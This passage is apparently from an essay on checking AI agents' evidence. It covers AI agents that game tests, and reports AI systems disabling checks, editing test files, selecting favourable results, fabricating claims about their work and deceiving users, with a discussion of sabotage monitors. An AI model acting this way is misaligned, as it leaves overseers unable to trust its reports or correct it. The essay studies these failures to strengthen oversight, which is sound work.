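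Rerunning a command is a good way to detect forged output, provided that the overseer does it on a machine the agent has not altered. A mismatch does not prove forgery, because some commands, such as one that prints the time, give different output on every run. Rerunning also does not show whether the command was worth running or whether the agent's notes are accurate. Willison is not entirely convinced by the design.

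Those notes matter because genuine output can make a false statement beside it more credible. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes a case from its own preparation. Its author was working on the paper with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which presented accurate tables of results alongside false claims about how the study was built. The model misdescribed the purpose of one script and wrongly stated that the paper lacked a certain measuring instrument. It had not verified the structure it was describing. The author noticed inconsistencies, checked the source documents and confronted the model, which replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine."

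Nobody had edited anything in this case, and an overseer who compared the tables with the result files would have found that they matched perfectly. But the match was about equally likely whether the claims about the script and the instrument were true or false, because the model could copy the tables correctly without any information about either.

### Changing the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) claimed speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and came with a "verified" dataset of about 30,000 kernels.

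The evidence was a set of scores from Sakana's own test harness, which was meant to check that a kernel gave the right answer and then time it. Some kernels bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in how the harness handled memory. Without that check, a very short running time may only mean that the kernel did not do the calculation. Outside readers exposed the problem by testing the published kernels. In a statement preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked one of these readers, who goes by main_horse. The company apologised, repaired the harness and began to revise its paper.

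Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares the system to a student marking its own homework, which fits the result but suggests more cunning than the method needs. The AI CUDA Engineer uses a kind of artificial evolution, in which it generates many kernels, tests them, and builds the next batch from the ones that did best. A kernel that skips the work is fast, so if it passes the test harness even once, it becomes a parent of later kernels. This can happen without a language model deciding to cheat. Sakana also had earlier warning of such problems, since it had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

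Later that year, a revised system from Sakana produced an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernels. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) judged more than 80 of these tasks open to exploitation. When they removed those tasks, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

Two of the kernels classed as cheats did not alter the harness. One ran 51 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row by one number. The kernel did exactly that, while the PyTorch version used a wasteful method. The other ran 124 times faster on a task that ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to 1. The list had only one entry, so the result was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced,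 and the kernel just returned that constant. Both kernels could give correct answers to the tasks as set. A search for tampering would have found none, because the flaws were in the tasks, and someone had to read the tasks to find them.

The original paper reported a median speedup of only 1.34 times over all 250 tasks, which could have made a careful reader suspicious of the speedups in the hundreds. A few absurd results hardly change a median. Those large speedups drew attention, but they were also the most likely to come from a broken test.

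CAISI's transcripts contain plainer examples from coding tasks. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an internal check sometimes failed because of overlapping data. The issue description suggested removing the duplicates. Instead, o4-mini commented out the check, so it no longer ran, and submitted the result as a repair. The unit tests passed, but the duplicates remained and the program could no longer detect them. CAISI found the edit with a language model that searches transcripts, and people then confirmed it. In five of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed by removing a check or adding code that fitted only the tests.

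Several models, including o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, also edited the test files, changing the expected answers or skipping tests that failed. These edits had no effect because the scoring system put the original test files back before grading. Restoring the files is easy and fully defeats this trick, but it did not restore the disabled check, which was part of the program that o4-mini was allowed to change.

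### Selecting favourable results

Shah's group also looked at p-hacking, which means repeating an experiment and reporting only the best outcome. A paper written this way presents a real test result as evidence that a method performs well, but omits that the system chose the method because of that result. The selection is visible in the logs of the other attempts.

Both research systems score experiments to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, took five candidate experiments from each, and ranked them by performance. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score, but left the scores on the training and validation data unchanged. Researchers may properly use training and validation data to choose a method. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

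| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data, original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| The same candidate, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data, original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| The same candidate, test scores reversed | 10% | 49% |

The test scores clearly drove the choice, especially in The AI Scientist v2. The systems' designers are partly to blame because they gave the scoring step access to the test results.

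Reporting only the best result can overstate a method's accuracy even when every number is real. Suppose that five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tests each on 1,000 examples. The scores will again vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The paper will then report about 71.7% for a method that is no better than the four it left out, and a reader who inspects that method's run will find nothing wrong with it.

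A system can also choose an easy test. When The AI Scientist v2 chose among 20 datasets without seeing earlier results, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory favored the top of the list, taking the first four datasets in 82% of its selections.

That mundane preference is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from selective reporting. In another experiment, the systems could report either or both of two accuracy measures, and the researchers arranged the data so that one measure came out lower. When the task description listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. An overseer who saw only the ten favourable reports would have had good reason to suspect p-hacking.

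Showboat also lets an agent choose which results to show. Its "pop" command removes the latest entry from a document, so an agent could delete every failed run and keep the first one that passes, as in the earlier example of repeated test runs. Willison reports only direct edits. Rerunning the commands in such a document might well confirm every remaining output without revealing the deleted runs.

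### What the transcripts preserved

METR scored its 44 incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). The agent did some of both in 25 incidents. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs.

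The difference between the 5 and the zero bears directly on which evidence to ask for. An agent usually takes the screenshots and assembles the demonstration as well as writing the report, but it does not write the transcript. In those 5 incidents a user could have looked harder at what the agent handed over and still accepted it, while the transcript would have given the agent away. An overseer with time for one more piece of evidence will therefore usually learn more from a record that the agent did not produce than from a longer or prettier demonstration that it did. (Scientists and auditors have formal rules for keeping evidence out of the hands of the party under examination.)

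Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps a language model detect flaws in research projects. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, and had the model look for it. Given only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% and 30%, a ratio of 2.6. Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and altered the logs to match, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. They also used an old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but even a better model could not recover information that a paper omits.

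Asking an agent what it did is a poor substitute for checking the log. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave hacking exercises to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All the models cheated to some extent. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

The finding that no agent erased its tracks should be treated with caution, because an agent that erased them well would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue of known incidents. Even if the 44 incidents had been drawn at random, a true rate of up to about 7% would still be plausible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides better support for the finding, reporting that agents that could complete long software projects did significantly worse on tasks that called for stealth. Overseers should not assume that this will remain true after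 early 2026.

Someone also has to examine the surviving record. Sakana had its kernels, harness and scores, but published the kernels without detecting the flaw. An outsider found it by running them.

### Why a catalogue cannot give a rate

It is tempting to read the 44 incidents as a measure of how often agents mislead people. The number of cases in a catalogue depends on several things at once:

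$$K = N \times p \times d \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that agents performed, $p$ is the share in which an agent misled its user, $d$ is the share of those that somebody discovered, and $s$ is the share of discoveries that reached the catalogue. Only $K$ is known. If one incident in 100 was discovered and included, there were 4,400 of them. If it was one in 100,000, there were 4.4 million, and in either case a rate would still require the number of tasks.

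METR acknowledges that its sources are selective. It took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting on a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Ranking the companies by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more. Some companies may also have withheld information. The catalogue grew out of an assessment of four AI developers, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any of them could withdraw without public notice or have private information removed. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

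The catalogue's proportions are no more reliable than its total, because people may discover careful deceptions less often than crude ones. Careful deception accounts for five of the 44 cases, or 11%, but this doesn't show that it is rare among misbehaving agents. If agents committed 100 crude deceptions and 100 careful ones, and people discovered half of the crude ones and only 5% of the careful ones, the catalogue would contain 50 crude cases and 5 careful ones. Careful deception would then make up 9% of the catalogue, although it made up half of the deceptions committed.

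CAISI's figures come closer to a rate, because Hamin and Edelman searched whole sets of logs and knew how many runs they had examined. Successful cheating by disabling checks or fitting code to the tests appeared in 0.2% of the logs from one set of coding tasks, compared with the 4.8% for crashed servers. They present both figures as lower bounds because their search tool may have missed cases. METR lists only agents that deliberately acted against the user's intention, while CAISI counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model could have known. GPT-4o's crashed server therefore belongs in CAISI's figures, but it would enter METR's catalogue only if someone could show that the model knew it was going beyond the task.

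## Who runs the test in experimental science and auditing

An overseer who doubts an agent's demonstration can have someone else run the test. But unless the overseer watches the test and understands it, they still have to rely on someone's account of the result. Experimental scientists faced this problem in the seventeenth century, and auditors have since written detailed rules about who may handle evidence.

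### Boyle's air-pump and its witnesses

In about 1659 the natural philosopher Robert Boyle acquired an air-pump, a machine with a hand-cranked piston that drew air out of a large glass globe. In one experiment he put a mercury barometer inside the globe. The mercury, which normally stood about 29 inches high, fell almost to the bottom as the pump removed the air, and Boyle concluded that air pressure had been holding it up.

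Boyle's air pump was expensive and hard to operate, so very few people saw his experiments. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Shapin and Schaffer set out to explain how the results became public facts anyway. Their chapter *Seeing and Believing* argues that an experiment witnessed by only one man, however well controlled, did not establish a "matter of fact". Boyle had to extend the experience to other people, which he did through the pump itself, a particular way of writing, and rules of conduct for experimenters who disagreed.

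Boyle performed the barometer experiment in front of three mathematics professors, one of them Christopher Wren, and named them in print. He compared witnesses to an experiment with witnesses in a murder trial, where the law usually required at least two. The comparison works only if the witnesses are independent. Three professors who watch the same dial through the same glass can rule out a lie by Boyle, but they would all miss a fault hidden in the machine.

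People who could not attend Boyle's experiments had to rely on his written accounts. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), calls Boyle's method "virtual witnessing" because Boyle included enough circumstantial detail for readers to picture an experiment they had not seen. Boyle also published failures. He had expected two smooth marble discs, which cling together in ordinary air, to separate inside the emptied globe of his air pump, but he reported that they stayed together. A reader who finds failures in an account has some reason to think that the author did not pick out only the successes. An overseer lacks that evidence when an agent hands over one passing log and leaves out the other nine runs.

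Thomas Hobbes was not persuaded by Boyle's air-pump experiments. In his *Dialogus physicus* (1661), one speaker asks whether anyone who wishes may come and give an opinion on the experiments, and learns that the experimenters' meeting place is not public. Hobbes was never a member of the Royal Society, where Boyle showed his work. He also argued that air leaked past the pump's piston, so the globe was never empty and the experiments could not show what happens in an empty space.

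Both of Hobbes's objections had merit, although physicists today side with Boyle about the barometer. Restricted access doesn't make a result false, but it means fewer people might notice a mistake, and it lets the owner of the apparatus choose them. Boyle admitted that the pump leaked but replied that the leak was too small to matter. He later had a new version built with the cylinder under water to keep air out.

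A reader who doubted Boyle could in principle build another pump. In practice, Shapin and Schaffer found, nobody in the 1660s got one working from the printed description alone, without having seen a pump or having had help from someone who had. Nearly everyone who accepted the result therefore accepted testimony about a demonstration. The same is true of most people who rely on a demonstration by an AI agent. A programmer may watch the tests run, but the programmer's manager sees a green tick, the customer reads a sentence in a release note, and each of them depends on the honesty and competence of the people in between. (Philosophers disagree about when such dependence is reasonable.)

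### The experimenter's regress

Soon after Boyle published, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and found that water purged of dissolved air did not fall in its tube when he pumped the air out of the globe around it. Boyle's circle could not reproduce this and suspected that Huygens's pump leaked. Huygens thought that any pump that failed to produce the effect must be leaking. The English did not see the effect with their own equipment until Huygens came to London in 1663.

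Until then, nobody could tell which pump was better without knowing whether the water should fall, and nobody could know that without a good pump. The sociologist Harry Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratories had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. That could mean that no waves were strong enough to detect, or that the other detectors were worse than Weber's. Collins argued that physicists could not escape the circle by experiment alone, and that social factors such as reputation and persuasion helped end the dispute.

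Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. They had measured their detectors' sensitivity by feeding in artificial pulses of known energy, and they had found an error in one of Weber's computer programs. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the two recordings were actually about four hours apart. Collins answered that none of this was logically compelling, since real waves might not resemble the artificial pulses. That is true, but an overseer rarely needs logically compelling evidence. A method that finds "coincidences" between events four hours apart will find them whether or not there are waves, so its positive results have a likelihood ratio near 1.

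For most of an agent's work the regress does not arise, because the overseer knows what success looks like and can check, for example, whether a reservation is in the database. Ma and colleagues disabled part of a program and reran the tests. This resembles the use of artificial pulses, because it shows whether the tests can detect a known fault.

The regress does arise when the question is whether a model would ever secretly work against its developer. A good monitor would catch such behaviour, but a monitor that has never caught any may be bad or may have had nothing to catch. Suppose that evaluators plant examples of sabotage in the records and a monitor flags 95% of them and nothing else. If real sabotage is equally easy to spot, the monitor is 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely to raise no flags when no sabotage has occurred as when there has been one attempt. If real sabotage is subtler and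 the monitor would flag only 30% of it, the ratio falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The planted examples can't show which ratio is right. Collins made the same objection to the artificial pulses, but it is stronger here because a capable model might choose a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to plant.

### Two public crashes

In July 1984, in front of spectators and television cameras, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove an unmanned train at 100 miles an hour into a flask of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel. The crash wrecked the locomotive but only superficially damaged the flask, and the board presented this as proof that its flasks were safe.

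In December 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in the Californian desert. Its tanks held kerosene with an additive that was supposed to stop the fuel from forming the fine mist that makes fires after a crash so fierce. The organisers had placed steel structures to rip open the wings, but the plane came down at an angle and one of the structures cut into an engine. A fireball engulfed the plane, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out.

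Collins compared the two events in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988). In an experiment, he argued, even the people running it do not know what will happen, and specialists may argue for years over what the outcome means. A demonstration comes afterwards, when the organiser has enough control to display a known effect to people who could not judge an experiment. The train crash was a demonstration, because the board had already done calculations, drop tests and trials with scale models, and had good reason to expect the flask to survive. Television viewers thought they were watching an experiment whose result they could judge for themselves. Critics from Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen the conditions, and that a flask thrown against something rigid, such as a bridge abutment, might fare worse.

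The organisers of the plane crash, which they called the Controlled Impact Demonstration, also meant to display a success. Collins thought that once the result surprised them, the crash was better understood as an experiment, and specialists did disagree about it. Supporters of the additive pointed out that nobody had planned for an engine to be severed and argued that ordinary fuel would have burned even more fiercely, while most viewers simply saw that the fuel had failed.

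Collins was right that the public could misread both crashes, but an overseer should ask whether a test would fail if the claim were false, rather than whether the organiser already knows the result. A teacher who drops a feather and a coin in a vacuum tube knows that they will land together, and the pupils still learn from seeing it. Similarly, an agent that has run a test in private and then repeats it for the overseer gives evidence, as long as a broken program would have failed. The train crash was about as strong as evidence gets that this flask could survive being hit by this train. It was much weaker evidence that these flasks are safe in any likely accident, because flasks with a weakness that only hitting a bridge abutment would reveal could have passed just as easily.

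The organiser's knowledge matters because it helps with choosing the conditions. An agent that has spent an hour debugging a form knows which inputs still crash it, and can give a truthful, unrehearsed-looking tour that avoids them all. The remedy is for the overseer to name the inputs after the agent has stopped changing the program. (A later section models a test that the examined party chooses for itself.)

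### How auditors keep control of evidence

An auditor has to judge a company's accounts using evidence that is mostly in the company's own files. AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above what the company's staff tell them. It also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside, and original documents above copies.

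Cash in a bank account should be easy to verify, because the bank knows the balance and has little reason to lie about it. The auditor asks the bank, and the bank's reply is called a confirmation. AS 2310, the US standard on confirmations, makes the auditor responsible for choosing which items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies, so that neither passes through the company under audit. Auditors may not rely solely on negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong, because a recipient who doesn't reply may have agreed with the figure or thrown the request away.

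Wirecard, a German payments company, is the best-known recent case of what can happen otherwise. Its books included €1.9 billion that trustees supposedly held in Asian banks. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that the money existed. The two Philippine banks that were meant to hold it, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that the documents for the deposits were fake and that Wirecard was not their customer. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

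EY had approved the accounts for years before that. According to the *Financial Times*, between 2016 and 2018 its auditors did not ask OCBC, a bank in Singapore, directly about the large sums Wirecard claimed to have there. They relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud by several parties in different countries, designed to deceive auditors. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

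The US standards did not govern this audit, but the international standard on confirmations also tells auditors to keep control of the process. Invented figures show why. Suppose that an auditor thinks 19 out of 20 claimed accounts are real. A real account always produces a convincing letter, but a dishonest trustee can also produce one for 95% of fictitious accounts. Receiving a letter from the trustee raises the odds that the account is real from 19 to 1 to

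$$19 \times \frac{1}{0.95} = 20$$

to 1, which is hardly any change. If the auditor writes to the bank, and a bank confirms only one fictitious account in 100, the reply raises the odds to 1,900 to 1. Both letters might carry the same logo and the same figures.

Direct contact can also fail. BDO reported that one of its junior employees appeared to have forged a certificate for Wirecard. An auditor who had written to that employee would have followed the procedure and still received a false answer. Auditors also need to identify the right recipient, and it is safer to use an address they have looked up than one the company supplies.

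Much of what agents give overseers, such as screenshots and pasted test output, is the kind of evidence EY accepted in the Wirecard audit. An overseer who follows the auditors' rule checks with the source directly, through a channel the agent didn't supply. If the agent says that a payment went through, the overseer queries the payment provider with separate credentials. Confirmation from a second agent isn't independent if that agent gets its instructions and files from the first, and it has the same weakness as confirmation from Wirecard's trustee.

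### Terms for outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies are also examined parties. They publish claims about how safe their models are, and most of the evidence is on their own computers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic says it will instead show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, an offer much like the one Boyle made to people who would never see his pump.

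OpenAI's earlier terms were much more restrictive. The company stated in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including any work an assessor produced with them. An assessor needed written permission to tell anyone about an alarming finding in such a model.

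The new arrangements give evaluators more freedom, but the companies still control a good deal. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit behind the catalogue of incidents, began working in Anthropic's offices in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions that Apollo made public.

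| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Four months with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
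| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

The companies also influence who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Transluce says that OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but an auditor who cannot get the evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and readers know how to interpret that. The nearest equivalent in the evaluators' terms of engagement is the right to explain what a company withheld, which may be the most valuable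 right they have. A reader who knows that Transluce asked for a set of records and did not get them can take that into account when judging its conclusion.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer about whether models act against their users.

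One of Apollo's terms seems odd given the rule on confirmations. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Auditors do not treat the staff's word as sufficient either, but when an employee tells them something damaging, they look for corroboration and do not need management's signature before using the statement. Under Apollo's terms, an employee's uncorroborated warning can be published only if OpenAI, the company it concerns, attests to it. Attestation strengthens the statement in one respect, because OpenAI is then answerable for it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

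Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focused on these conversations. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, also pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

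Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public report will cover only released models. If the unreleased model behaves worse, the public report could be accurate and still mislead readers about the company's riskiest system.

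OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay doesn't alter the evidence and can be sensible, for instance while engineers fix a security hole described in a report. But these companies replace their models every few months or faster, so a finding published after the next release applies to a system that fewer people are using.

### When redactions remove the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under the new arrangement at Anthropic, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,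 and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

That last remark matters because, with ambiguous evidence, another expert who saw the same documents might have reached a different conclusion, and no outside expert can now try. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, readers would have lost little by taking METR's word for it. METR's staff, like Boyle's professors, are the witnesses. Readers have their names and their conclusion, but not most of the circumstantial detail needed to judge for themselves.

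Redaction had been far less of a problem a few months earlier. METR reported that in its February and March exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. The subject had since changed from whether agents might misbehave to how Anthropic does its research, which a competitor would like to know. Deeper access probably also leads to more redaction because it uncovers more secrets. The increase in redaction therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive.

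Financial audits suggest that people can trust an evaluation even when most of its evidence is confidential. An auditor's published opinion contains almost none of the underlying evidence, but investors can rely on it because standards specify what the auditor must check and a regulator can inspect the auditor's working papers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI evaluation lacks such standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model's good scores on alignment tests may show only that its training taught it to game them. Until there are agreed methods, Cotra would rather have the evidence in public, where others can argue about it, than an "audit" that rests on private judgement. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, acknowledging in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded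 evaluation* (2026) that there were not yet standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few people, its staff have by METR's own account strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. These are fair objections to Anthropic's comparison of METR with a bank examiner, since an examiner can enter a bank without the bank's consent. They don't show that METR's reports are worthless as evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which one would not expect from an evaluator trying to please Anthropic.

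Regulators could obtain some evidence without resident evaluators. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes that an examiner pick one recent decision that involved an AI system, such as the low priority it gave to a safety complaint, and ask the organisation to reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The file should show the input, the output, any human changes, the exact version of the system and the person responsible. The organisation still keeps the records and could falsify them. But if the examiner picks the case after the decision was made, the organisation cannot prepare a flattering one in advance, and a missing file is also informative. The drill loses this advantage if the organisation chooses the case, as it would when practising on its own.

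### A randomised test of who pays the auditor

Histories, scandals and catalogues of incidents show that a method of controlling evidence can fail, but not how often it does. Thousands of auditors may have accepted documents from a client's trustee without harm because the money was there. Professional rules are somewhat stronger evidence because they draw on many failures and on the experience of people who had to live with the results, but a rule can also survive because it protects auditors in court. A likelihood ratio cannot be calculated from either the standard on confirmations or Wirecard's collapse.

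*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a good experiment on who should choose and pay the examiner. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, even where the true figures were well above it. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

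Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. But METR and Accenture may well be more scrupulous than the auditors in Gujarat, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. The Gujarat study also changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the funding source from that of the repeat measurements. Those measurements were possible because any competent engineer could put a probe into the same chimney. To repeat METR's work at Anthropic, an engineer would need Anthropic's permission to enter and would then have to decide what to measure.

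## Proofs, certificates and reports with evidence attached

An overseer does not need to know who ran the test if the answer is easy to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post on hard problems, describes a hypothetical Meta employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if an agent hands over 300 names, a simple program can check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. It makes no difference whether the agent found the group by a clever search, by luck or by copying someone else's list.

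This works only when the agent reports that such a group exists. If it reports that none exists, it has no list to hand over, and the overseer must trust the report or repeat the search.

### A certificate worked by hand

A certificate is extra output that lets someone confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. That is a bare statement, and the program could be wrong. But suppose it adds the equation

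$$18 = 4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198.$$

The overseer can now prove the answer in three steps:

1. Divide both numbers by 18. Since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18, the number 18 is a common divisor.
2. Work out the right-hand side of the equation. It is 1,008 − 990, which is indeed 18.
3. Take any number that divides both 252 and 198. It also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, and therefore their difference, 18. A number that divides 18 cannot be larger than 18.

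So 18 is the greatest common divisor, and the argument uses no facts about the program. Even a faulty or dishonest program couldn't have produced a valid certificate for a wrong answer. If it had answered 36, 198 would not have divided evenly. If it had answered 9, both divisions would have worked, but it couldn't have supplied the equation, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. Apart from errors in the overseer's own arithmetic, the probability of seeing a valid certificate for a wrong answer is zero, so the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

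The program gets the numbers 4 and 5 with almost no extra work. Euclid's method finds the divisor by repeated division. 252 divided by 198 leaves 54, 198 divided by 54 leaves 36, and 54 divided by 36 leaves 18. Working backwards through these remainders gives the equation, and the overseer doesn't need to know how the program found it.

Computer scientists call a program that supplies such proof with every answer a certifying algorithm. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the idea for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after one of its programs wrongly declared that a network could not be drawn without crossing lines. Someone had sent them a drawing that showed it could. Later versions returned a drawing when the answer was yes, and when it was no, a part of the network that mathematicians had already proved impossible to draw without crossings. Some negative answers can therefore have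 short certificates too, but only where a theorem provides one.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to software. A supplier attaches a formal proof that a program obeys a safety rule, such as never touching memory that belongs to other programs. The customer's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the customer doesn't have to trust the supplier about safety. But a network filter with a valid proof could still block the wrong messages, because the proof covers only the safety rule.

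### Three points and one image

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. He had found the counterexample with the help of the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, such a map must be reversible, so no two points, however far apart, land in the same place.

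The counterexample is a map in three variables:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

It sends the point (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as a reader can see at a glance. It also sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) there. At that point 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the three coordinates are

$$-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

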